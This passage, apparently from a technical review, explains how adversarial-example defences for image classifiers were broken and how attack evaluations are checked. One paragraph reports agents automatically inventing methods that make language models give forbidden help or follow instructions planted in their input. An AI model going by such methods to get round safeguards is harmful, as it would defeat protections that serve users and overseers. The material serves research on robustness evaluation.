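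| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

The step rule here measures the distance to one chosen class. The full detector also included a version that accepted a change to any class, and that version caught almost none of these attacks.

With large steps, the attack nearly always passed the noise rule but usually failed the step rule. Using small steps made it pass the step rule more often and the noise rule less often. Yu and colleagues described the two rules as mutually exclusive for an attacker and reported a worst-case detection rate of 49%. They claimed only that the detector was a significant hurdle, not that it was impervious.

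The table shows a tradeoff between the two rules for their attack, but a better attack might avoid it. Natural pictures pass both rules, so the rules do not always conflict. It was still unclear whether a misclassified picture could pass both while staying within the size limit.

Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any optimiser could reduce all four terms of the loss together. They also found that the developers' version of PGD didn't take the sign of the gradient, as PGD usually does. The size of each step therefore depended on the size of the gradient, which can be 100,000 times smaller when the classifier is confident. The detector used the same code to count steps, so its count was a poor measure of distance from the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with standard PGD.

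They replaced the four-term loss with a search along a line:

1. Run 100 steps of standard PGD to get a very confident adversarial example, and draw a line from it to the original picture.
2. Test the picture halfway along the line against both rules.
3. If it passes the noise rule but fails the step rule, it is too far past the boundary, so move towards the original.
4. If it passes the step rule but fails the noise rule, it is too close to the boundary, so move towards the confident example.
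5. Keep halving the interval until a picture passes both rules. If a picture fails both, start again with a new adversarial example.

Every picture on the line is within the size limit, because both ends are. The evaluators first tried 1,000 evenly spaced points, but this was slow and sometimes missed a very narrow range in which both rules held. The halving search reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught no adversarial examples on either dataset. ImageNet is the fairer test, since the developers had warned that CIFAR-10 did not fit their assumptions about natural pictures.

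### Asymmetrical adversarial training

In *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) ran a better evaluation than either of these. They trained one detector per class. The "cat" detector, for example, learned to accept natural pictures of cats and reject pictures of everything else, even when PGD had altered those pictures to make the detector accept them. The training is asymmetrical because PGD alters only the pictures from other classes.

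They built two systems from these detectors. In the integrated system, an ordinary classifier chooses a class, and the detector for that class accepts or rejects the input. The generative system uses only the detectors. It chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the input if that score is too low.

Yin and colleagues attacked the integrated system through the classifier alone, through the detectors alone, and through both together. On MNIST, the detectors caught every adversarial example made for the classifier alone. The researchers also reported results for the combined attack, which was the most effective. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected the defence to hold, and wrote that its developers "seemed to have done everything right".

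The remaining problem was the combined attack's loss. Once the attack had fooled the classifier, it raised the highest score among all the wrong-class detectors, but the system uses only the detector for the predicted class. Suppose the classifier labels a picture of a cat "dog", the "dog" detector scores it −3, the "truck" detector scores it 0, and the threshold is 1. The attack can increase its loss by raising the "truck" score to 2, but the system still rejects the picture because of its "dog" score. The loss was therefore inconsistent in the sense described earlier. The attack on the generative system had a similar fault, because it could raise every detector's score equally without changing the predicted class.

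Tramèr and colleagues chose a wrong class in advance. Their attack first made the classifier output that class by a small margin, then raised the score of the matching detector. They repeated this for each of the nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10 and kept the best result. For the generative system, they first made the chosen detector's score the highest and then raised it further. With a limit of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy fell as follows:

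| System | Developers' attack | Attack with a matched loss |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 30% | 11% |
| Generative | 55% | 37% |

The generative system's 37% is below what standard adversarial training achieves. Both figures are above zero, though, and Tramèr and colleagues thought a stronger attack was unlikely to reduce them much. Doubling the number of steps and restarting ten times lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. They also suggested that training every detector on attacked pictures of every class might make the defence more robust. The "cat" detector, for example, had never been trained on attacked pictures of cats, so it had not learned to keep recognising them.

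### Why a very good detector implies a very good classifier

In the examples so far, the claimed detection rate looked doubtful only after somebody designed a new attack. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) offers a way to judge such claims beforehand. Tramèr proved that any system that can reject inputs and is robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is equally robust to changes of size ε/2.

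"Robust" here means that the system labels the original picture correctly and, for every picture within ε of it, either gives the correct label or rejects. Given a possibly attacked picture x̂, the new classifier works in two steps:

1. Run the original system on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and output the label of that picture.

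Suppose x̂ is within ε/2 of a clean picture x on which the original system is robust. The search will find something, because x itself is close enough and the system accepts it. Anything the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, and the system never accepts a picture in that range with a wrong label, so the output must be correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct about half as many.

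The search in step 2 would take far too much computation for a real network, so the theorem does not provide a usable classifier. It is still useful for checking claims, because the new classifier needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computation. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but it is hard to match that on new images. If he is right, a claim of 90% robust accuracy for a detector at 8/255 should be as surprising as a claim of 90% for a classifier at 4/255. The best classifier of the time reached about 79% at 4/255. Nobody has proved that extra computation cannot help, so this comparison can cast doubt on a claim but cannot refute it.

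Many papers report a detector's error rates separately. Tramèr converts them into a lower bound on the robust accuracy they claim:

```
claimed robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false positives + missed attacks + ordinary errors)
```

One CIFAR-10 detector had a false positive rate of 20%, missed 19% of attacks and was paired with a classifier that got 5% of ordinary inputs wrong. Subtracting these three rates from 100% gives a robust accuracy of at least 56% for the combined system at an ℓ2 distance of 4. This implies that a classifier with 56% robust accuracy exists at a distance of 2, where the best known classifier managed 10%. The detector's developers had used an adaptive attack, so this comparison can raise doubts even about an evaluation that appears thorough.

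Tramèr applied the same test to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any then known. None of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough, and later attacks had already broken many of the detectors. The most common cause of the implausible results was that developers had measured detection of a few fixed attacks and treated the result as the worst case.

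A detector can pass this test and still provide no protection. The claims for *The Odds Are Odd* amounted to 66% robust accuracy at 8/255, which looked plausible compared with 79% for the best classifier at 4/255, but score matching reduced its detection rate to zero. The theorem also needs a distance measure for which going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. The usual measure for stickers and other patches, the number of neighbouring pixels changed, does not have this property.

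Under the theorem, a system that can reject inputs might still tolerate changes up to twice as large as one that cannot. Results with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern closely. One classifier had 39% guaranteed accuracy at 4/255, and a counterpart with a reject option had 37% at 8/255.

### Joint attacks since 2020

All of these attacks date from 2017 to 2020, and each needed a loss or search designed for one detector. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) introduced a more general method. Adding the classifier's loss to the detector's can fail because a step that helps with one may undo progress on the other. The 2021 attack works on one goal at a time and removes the part of each step that would affect the other.

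For example, suppose the direction (1, 0) helps to fool the classifier and the direction (−2, 1) helps to evade the detector. A step along their sum, (−1, 1), works against fooling the classifier. If the classifier is already fooled, the new method removes the −2 and moves along (0, 1). A small step in that direction helps to evade the detector without changing the classifier's answer. The attack reduced four leading detection defences to 0% accuracy with a 0% detection rate. Developers can also use it for training. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposes training detectors against attacks that target the detector and the classifier together.

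Several recent papers test detectors with joint attacks, which aim to cause misclassification and evade detection together. *GraphRectify* (2026) uses them in its final evaluation. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends attacking each detector directly and reporting how often the attack succeeded, so that a weak attack does not make the detector look strong. *USAD* (2026) gives the attacker full access and a single objective, the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic. It has the same weakness as the summed scores described earlier, so a failed attack would be weaker evidence of robustness than it appears.

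Tests with fixed attacks also remain common. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on PGD examples and tests it on four other attacks, and also against an attacker who knows the detector. *FeatureLens* (2025) describes three test scenarios, none of which involves an attacker who adapts to the detector: familiar attacks, unfamiliar attacks, and pictures designed to make a model ignore its safety training.

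A detector's good results on unfamiliar attacks can be misleading, as they were for Roth and colleagues. On one of their networks, the detector caught 96.1% of the examples from one attack not used in training and 91.6% from another, but neither attack was designed to copy the scores of an ordinary picture.

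## Ensembles, added parts and standard attack suites

Some defences combine several classifiers into an ensemble, which answers by majority vote or by averaging its members' scores. An adversarial example that fools one member may not fool the others. If an attack fooled each of three members 30% of the time, independently, it would fool two or more of them only 21.6% of the time. The real rate can be higher, because different models tend to make the same mistakes and an attacker can search for a single change that fools two members at once.

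Testing an ensemble's members separately gives little information about their joint decision. Suppose three members decide by majority vote, and for each member, 40 out of 100 images have some permitted change that causes an error. The vote fails on an image only if a single change causes errors in at least two members. The members have 120 failures between them and each failed vote requires at least two, so the vote fails on at most 60 images. It may fail on none, if the changes that cause errors in one member never do so in another. The ensemble's robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

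Developers have also tested ensembles with adversarial examples made for another model. Tramèr and colleagues point out that two networks with the same architecture can differ a lot internally if their training started from different random weights, so these attacks are often weak. The best ones typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

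### Three ensembles attacked as a whole

Three of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study were ensembles. Verma and Swami (2019) based one of them on error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair a few wrong bits. Each class gets a binary codeword, and a separate classifier learns to predict each bit. The system answers with the class whose codeword is nearest to the predicted bits. If "cat" is 00000 and "dog" is 11100, one wrong bit leaves the answer at "cat", but two wrong bits among the first three change it to "dog".

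The developers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 0.031 (about 8/255), and nearly 40% with changes of up to 0.5. They took this decline as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy should have been far lower at 0.5, where an attacker can turn any picture grey.

The cause was a numerically unstable final step. The code passed each classifier's raw score through a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and then took a logarithm. Attacks then applied a softmax and a second logarithm to calculate their loss. At 32-bit precision, a sigmoid turns scores of 20 and 30 into exactly 1, so the difference between them and the gradient are both lost. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and used a loss that compares raw scores, which cut accuracy to below 20%. Accuracy fell below 5% when they then targeted each of the nine wrong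 classes in turn, from five random starting points each, and kept any adversarial example found along the way.

EMPIR takes a majority vote of three networks, one that stores its numbers at full precision and two that use only 2 or 4 bits. Tramèr and colleagues attacked this voting defence, mentioned earlier, by averaging the members' outputs. The average can disagree with the vote. If one member gives a picture of a cat 100% for "dog", and the other two give it 60% for "cat" and 40% for "dog", the average is 60% for "dog" but the vote is still "cat". The attack nevertheless reduced accuracy to 1.5% after 100 steps of PGD at a limit of 0.031. EMPIR's developers had reported 13.5% at a limit of 0.1. The larger limit permits every change that the smaller one does, so the true accuracy at 0.1 should be no higher than at 0.031.

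The third ensemble's training objective rewarded its members for disagreeing about the wrong classes. Its developers tested it with many attacks, but these were similar and revealed much less than two different attacks that Tramèr and colleagues used later. Three of the developers' main attacks were close variants of PGD, each run for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for longer with larger steps, which reduced accuracy from 48% to 7%, as described earlier. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted picture and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, and accuracy fell to 0%.

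### An added part that undid adversarial training

k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), a defence by Xiao and colleagues (2020), keeps the k largest values after each layer and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and a layer produces 3.00, 2.01 and 2.00. The third value becomes zero, but if it rises by 0.02 it survives and the second becomes zero instead, so the next layer receives a quite different input. Xiao and colleagues designed k-WTA this way to make gradients useless. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, they reported 13.1% accuracy for an ordinarily trained network and 50.0% for one with adversarial training.

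Tramèr and colleagues plotted the network's scores around ordinary images and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1%. A gradient describes only the flat stretch it was calculated on, so they averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the current image at each of 100 steps, about two million gradient calculations per image. Accuracy fell to 0% with ordinary training and 0.16% with adversarial training.

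Adversarial training alone would have done much better. The adversarially trained network in the first section, though a different model, kept 45.8% accuracy under the same limit. Adding k-WTA removed nearly all the protection of adversarial training, probably because the attack used in training was too weak, as with the colour-encoding defence and ME-Net.

Removing the parts in turn, as described earlier, reveals this kind of damage. For k-WTA, the evaluator compares four versions: the plain network, k-WTA alone, adversarial training alone, and both together. Under the developers' weak attack, the version with both looks most robust. When the evaluator designs an attack for each version, adversarial training alone is by far the most robust, and adding k-WTA to the plain network doesn't help either.

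### What AutoAttack runs

Many of these errors came from badly chosen settings, which suggested that a standard test could prevent them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, the suite that several earlier sections have mentioned. It runs four attacks that need no tuning:

- Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss. It begins with large steps and halves them when fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best result has stopped improving. After each halving it restarts from the best picture so far.
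- Auto-PGD with a new loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class.
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

The new loss, called the difference of logits ratio, deals with overconfident classifiers. Its basic form is

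```
DLR(x, y) = − ( z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i ) / ( z_(1) − z_(3) )
```

Here z_y is the raw score of the correct class, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 5, 4 and 1 and the first class correct, the loss is −(5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = −0.25. Multiplying every score by 100 changes neither the classifier's answer nor this loss. With cross-entropy, the same multiplication pushes the correct class's probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with almost exactly this problem, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD work much better.

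Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For all but two, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, and for 13 the reduction was more than 10%. They recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as a replacement for adaptive attacks.

### RobustBench and the state of the leaderboard

Before AutoAttack, developers reported a defence's accuracy under their own attacks, so a defence could rank highly because they had tested it badly. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up public leaderboards for which the organisers test every model with AutoAttack at the same perturbation limit. Each of the suite's four attacks runs only on the images for which the previous ones failed, so an image counts as robust only if all four fail. If anyone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, a separate column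 shows the lower accuracy.

The organisers exclude three kinds of model because they know of no standard attack that evaluates them reliably:

- models whose gradients are zero, for instance because they round their inputs
- models that make random choices
- models that run an optimisation loop on each input

These rules exclude most of the preprocessors and purifiers in earlier sections. For the remaining models, AutoAttack seems accurate. When the organisers described the top three CIFAR-10 entries in 2021, the strongest known attack on each lowered accuracy by at most 0.06 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. But that attack partly consisted of AutoAttack, so the close agreement is weaker evidence of AutoAttack's accuracy than it seems.

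AutoAttack can overstate robustness even for a model that satisfies the rules. RobustBench listed a k-WTA model whose developers had reported 52.4% accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and running Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one reduced it to 7.4%. Square Attack had been far more effective than the gradient attacks, which is a sign of gradient masking. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks. AutoAttack also overstated the robustness of the dummy-class defence described earlier, since a loss designed for that defence halved the accuracy AutoAttack had measured.

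Progress on the leaderboard has been slow. The top CIFAR-10 entry in 2021 had 66.56% robust accuracy at 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) put the best result at just over 70%, compared with about 100% on unattacked images. For ImageNet at 4/255, *VanillaBench* (July 2026) lists MeanSparse Swin-L, a large network, with 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% on unattacked images. In the *VanillaBench* comparison, no robust CIFAR-10 model matched the accuracy of an undefended network of the same architecture on unattacked images, and the directly comparable ones were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points behind.

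RobustBench's organisers observed in 2021 that the best entries were all variants of adversarial training, with additions such as extra data. This pattern was visible because RobustBench used a fixed suite of attacks. If it had relied on developers' own tests, several of the defences in this and earlier sections would have ranked alongside these entries.

### Near the top with almost no robustness

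Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built a defence for which AutoAttack gives a very inaccurate estimate of robustness. They did not propose it for use. They placed a small denoising network (the "front end") before an existing classifier and trained only the front end, on adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data. The learning rate was so small that the front end hardly changed its input. The front end contains no rounding or other step that obviously destroys gradients.

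The combined system was nevertheless very resistant to gradient attacks. A ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10 with a front end had 91% accuracy without an attack, 88% under standard PGD and 75% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks. Square Attack then exposed the problem by reducing accuracy to 1%, so the suite worked as intended for a single model.

Boytsov and colleagues then trained three such models and had the system choose one at random for each query or gradient calculation. Square Attack compares the loss before and after each change, but in this system a difference could also come from a switch of model. The ResNet-18 ensemble kept 74% accuracy under this attack. The front end weakened the gradient attacks and the random choice weakened the gradient-free attack, so every part of the suite failed.

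The table compares the paper's best ensemble on each dataset with the best RobustBench entry it cited. The paper's version of AutoAttack combined Square Attack with a form of Auto-PGD that averaged gradients over the random choices. The adaptive attack was a form of BPDA.

| Dataset | Ensemble under AutoAttack | Ensemble under the adaptive attack | Best RobustBench entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 74% | 5% | 71.1% |
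| CIFAR-100 | 54% | 3% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 63% | 0% | 59.6% |

The tests used 500 images for each CIFAR dataset and 200 for ImageNet, so the AutoAttack figures are uncertain by 5 to 9 percentage points. The gap between the second and third columns is many times larger than that.

For the adaptive attack, the researchers simply ignored the front end and used the gradient of the bare classifier, because the front end returned almost the same picture it received. Leaving out a preprocessor gave the most misleading results elsewhere, but here it was the best method.

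Adversarial training made the false appearance of robustness stronger. When Boytsov and colleagues used classifiers that had been adversarially trained with a perturbation limit of 2/255, the ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Adversarial examples made for the bare classifiers reduced its accuracy to 18.2%.

RobustBench would have excluded these ensembles because they are randomised. But developers also run AutoAttack outside RobustBench, and Boytsov and colleagues say that its warning about randomised models is easy to miss. The AutoAttack version recommended for such models contains only gradient attacks, which the front end weakens.

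Random choice alone doesn't explain the failure. Standard PGD left only 2% accuracy when the ensemble chose at random among three undefended ResNet-18 models without front ends, apparently because models with the same architecture share adversarial examples. When the researchers mixed three different architectures, each adversarially trained with a limit of 2/255, accuracy was 64% under PGD but 29% under AutoAttack, close to the members' average.

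*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) analyses another way that averaging over the members can fail, using simple linear classifiers. At each step, an averaged attack on the ensemble is equivalent to PGD on a single combined classifier. Suppose an ensemble has two members, and one weights two input features by (1, 0.1) and the other by (−1, 0.1). The average weights are (0, 0.1), so the attack ignores the first feature. But changing that feature might fool one of the members, which is used for half of the queries.

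### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

A serious proposal from the same year, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), also combines randomness with voting. It makes several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and gives them all to one network. Small classifiers attached to the network's intermediate layers each score the classes, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores. For each class, CrossMax takes the third-highest score after two adjustments, so that one or two layers with extreme scores cannot decide the answer.

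The developers claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. As further evidence of robustness, they pointed out that pictures altered to make the model predict another class often looked like that class to people. This happens with robust models but rarely with ordinary ones, whose adversarial changes look like noise.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its developers' released code and attacked it with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The larger models behind some of the original results were not public. The table shows average accuracy on 100 images over ten runs. From the fourth row onwards, each attack adds to the one above it.

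| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Search with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax during the search for adversarial images. The researchers tested the resulting images on the full defence, including CrossMax, so the drop shows that CrossMax had been masking gradients.

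Zhang and colleagues report success rates on CIFAR-100 of 52% for AutoAttack and over 85% for their own adaptive attack. Both rates include the 36% of images that the model got wrong without any attack. AutoAttack therefore reduced the model's 64% accuracy by about 16 percentage points, and the adaptive attack reduced it by about 50.

The first version of this evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025) found an error in it. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* explains that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's result instead of the original picture, so changes could grow to 160/255. The evaluators acknowledged the error, and the figures in the table come from their corrected version.

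Fort also reported a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence under a correctly limited attack. Both the model and the attack differed from those that gave 13.8%, so the two results are compatible. The new figure is still less than half of the original 48%, so the two sides agree that the defence is much weaker than first claimed and disagree mainly about how much robustness remains.

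Fort also objects to the limit itself. He showed a lecture audience two successfully attacked pictures with a short list of possible classes, and most people made the same mistake as the model, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. If a permitted change alters what a picture shows, counting the model's answer as an error is unfair. Two pictures are too few to show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their own adversarial examples had an interpretable change, while others did not seem to. They also point out that ME-Net's gradients had been interpretable, although it had little robustness.

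### Can evaluation be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences they tested. Croce and Hein thought the field needed a test that works without expert tuning, because even developers who followed the published guidelines had evaluated their defences badly. The two positions are compatible if researchers use an automatic suite such as AutoAttack as a first test, then design specific attacks only for defences that pass.

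Zhang and colleagues broke Ensemble Everything Everywhere using only existing techniques. They describe evaluation as mainly a matter of applying known methods rigorously until the defence breaks or every attempt has failed. This weakens the case against automation, because an AI agent that can read a defence's code and choose among those methods might do this work, even though a fixed attack suite cannot.

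In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models could break adversarial defences. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code and managed to run 51 implementations from 46 papers. An agent receives the code, 1,000 images and a perturbation limit, and must produce adversarial examples. It succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half its unattacked level. The benchmark also includes 24 defences that Google had rewritten in short, clear code for a self-study course.

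The agent works through four steps. These are the numbers of real defences for which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first version of the study, completed each one:

| Step | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful one-step gradient attack | 13 |
| Extend this to PGD and succeed | 11 |

Of the 40 failures, 29 happened before any attack began. In 20 of those, the agent could not get the defence to run in a usable form, often because the defence processed its input in a complicated way. In the other nine, the agent could not make the defence differentiable. No model succeeded on any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version did not have. When the gradients existed but pointed in useless directions, the agent never found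 the right remedy. This failure matters most here, because choosing the remedy is what makes an attack adaptive.

Results improved within months. In the version of *AutoAdvExBench* presented at ICML 2025, the best single model named, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real defences. Several agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the rewritten ones. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what agents could do in late 2026. They also measure the ability to work with untidy research code as much as the ability to design attacks.

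Agents can now also invent attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), language-model agents repeatedly modified attack algorithms and measured the results. Their methods outperformed more than 30 existing ones at making language models give forbidden help or follow instructions planted in their input, and also worked on other models and tasks. The agents had a clear score to improve, as they would when attacking an image defence. However, their targets were language models, and the layered filters around deployed language models are harder to attack.

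These results count against the broad claim that adaptive evaluation cannot be automated, but they do not make a failed automatic attack good evidence of robustness. If an agent produces a picture within the limit that fools the complete defence, anyone can check it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the defence may be robust or the agent may have had an unrelated problem, such as being unable to install an old library. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a successful attack in their benchmark may not prove that the original defence is broken, because they sometimes had to use simplified versions or poorly chosen settings.

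## Checking whether the evaluation itself worked

A failed attack by a human evaluator is as hard to interpret as one by an AI agent. Even an attack on the complete defence may fail because it is too weak or its code has a bug, so evaluators need ways to test the attack as well as the defence.

### Results that a working attack should not produce

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that need little extra work. Each compares results whose order the evaluator can predict in advance:

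- More steps should not help the defence. An attack that runs for 100 steps can keep the best picture it has found so far, so it should succeed at least as often as a single-step attack. Once the attack has run long enough, doubling the steps should make no difference.
- A larger perturbation limit should not help the defence either, because it permits every change that the smaller limit did.
- An unlimited attack should always succeed, since the attacker could simply swap in a picture of something else. If it fails, the evaluator is applying it incorrectly.
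- An adaptive attack should beat an oblivious one. An attacker who knows the defence can still use any attack that ignores it.
- Methods without gradients should not beat methods with them, because an attacker with gradients has more information. If they do, the defence is probably masking its gradients.

Carlini and colleagues advise making the last comparison image by image, because averages can hide a group of images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeded. They estimate that, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but gradient-free attacks may need over 100,000 queries. One earlier evaluation needed a million gradient steps. Stopping early is hard to justify, because few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

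The checks have exceptions. Random choices can defeat gradient-free attacks, as in the ensembles of Boytsov and colleagues, so their failure against a randomised defence is weak evidence. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a useless defence could pass every item on their list. The checks mostly compare attacks with one another, so the results can look consistent if all the attacks fail for the same reason.

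### Planting an adversarial example

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem by running the attack on a classifier that is guaranteed to have an adversarial example. They build this classifier from the defence itself, so anything in the defence that hinders the attack is likely to remain.

In most classifiers, the early layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer combines the features into a score for each class. The test replaces only the last layer. For each test image, the evaluator does the following:

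1. Draw random pictures from inside the norm ball and at least one from its boundary. For most defences, Zimmermann and colleagues drew 999 inner pictures and one at a corner of the ball, where every number differs from the original by the full ε.
2. Run all of these pictures through the defence's early layers to get their features.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the original and the inner pictures and one for the boundary picture. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this image.
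4. Run the original attack on the new classifier and record whether it finds a permitted picture in the second class.

The boundary picture is within the limit and belongs to the second class, so a strong enough attack should succeed. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

The test also has to be hard enough. To check this, the evaluator tries about as many random pictures as the attack would use. If these succeed nearly as often as the attack does, passing the test is only weak evidence that the attack works well. A test that is too hard is also misleading, because even a good attack may miss the planted example. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with a very hard version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, then comparing the attack with random search.

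For a defence with a detector, the planted picture must be one the detector accepts. But a detector tuned for the original task may reject almost nothing in the new one, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test, in which the attacker must find a picture the detector flags. A suitable attack should pass both versions.

They applied the test to the published evaluations of thirteen defences, and eleven failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences. The remaining two led to new findings:

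- One evaluation scored 0.04. Its code let some of the network's internal averages keep changing during the attack, so the attack was aiming at a moving target. With the averages fixed and 75 steps instead of 20, the score rose to 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.
- The other evaluation had attacked a classifier without regard to its detector. It scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. An attack on both parts scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

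An evaluation can pass the test and still be flawed, as both evaluations that passed were. One was for EMPIR, the majority vote of three networks described earlier. Its attack worked, but the developers had set it to move away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not reveal this error because the modified classifier labels every original picture correctly. In the other case, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. An attack may also find the planted example and still miss others in the real defence.

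A low score shows that the attack is poor evidence of the defence's strength, not that the defence is weak. All thirteen original evaluations turned out to be flawed, and eleven failed the test. This shows that the test catches most bad evaluations, but not how often it would reject a good one. The later, stronger attacks on the same defences provide some evidence on that. Nine passed and four failed, although all four had greatly reduced the defences' accuracy. Zimmermann and colleagues think that even better attacks probably exist for at least some of those four defences.

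### Finding out why an attack failed

The planted-example test can show that an attack is too weak but not what is wrong with it. Also in 2022, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, proposed six measurements that point to particular faults:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or calculating it causes an error | Use BPDA |
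| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at random points very close to the picture | Average over random points, as in EOT |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example along the way but returned a later picture that fails | Return the best picture found |
| Incomplete optimisation | In the last ten steps, the best loss still improved by at least 1% of its total range | Use more steps or a different step size |
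| Transfer failure | The picture fools the model used in the search but not the real defence | Include the missing parts in the search |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

The "transfer failure" indicator detects the partial testing described in earlier sections. The developers of one defence had attacked its classifier without the JPEG compression that precedes it. Robust accuracy was 74%, and the indicator triggered on 78% of images. When Pintor and colleagues included the compression using BPDA and made the attack aim for confident errors, robust accuracy fell to 1%.

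Pintor and colleagues found a simple programming fault, "silent success", in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. The code returned the last picture even if an earlier one had fooled the model.

On 100 images per defence, the repairs reduced the robust accuracy of seven defences from 32–95% to 0–9%. k-Winners-Take-All had the 9%, and two indicators still triggered for it after the repairs. This is consistent with the lower accuracy that Tramèr and colleagues had already reached against it. No indicator triggered for an undefended network or for a model with standard adversarial training.

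The indicators can be harder to interpret on strong models. Pintor and colleagues attacked six more recent defences, most of them listed on RobustBench, and the unconstrained attack failed on at least two of the ten images they checked for each. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. This may be too harsh, given how well AutoAttack's figures for the top RobustBench entries had held up. The failure of an unconstrained attack is a reason to look further, but it doesn't show how wrong the figure at 8/255 is. Pintor and colleagues also caution that a different attack might succeed even if no indicator triggers.

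### Sabre and its four versions

Sabre is a preprocessor that filters noise out of an input before an adversarially trained classifier labels it. IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, accepted the paper describing it in 2024. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, points out that its published results already contained several warning signs:

- Accuracy was about 93% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, where an attacker can turn any picture grey.
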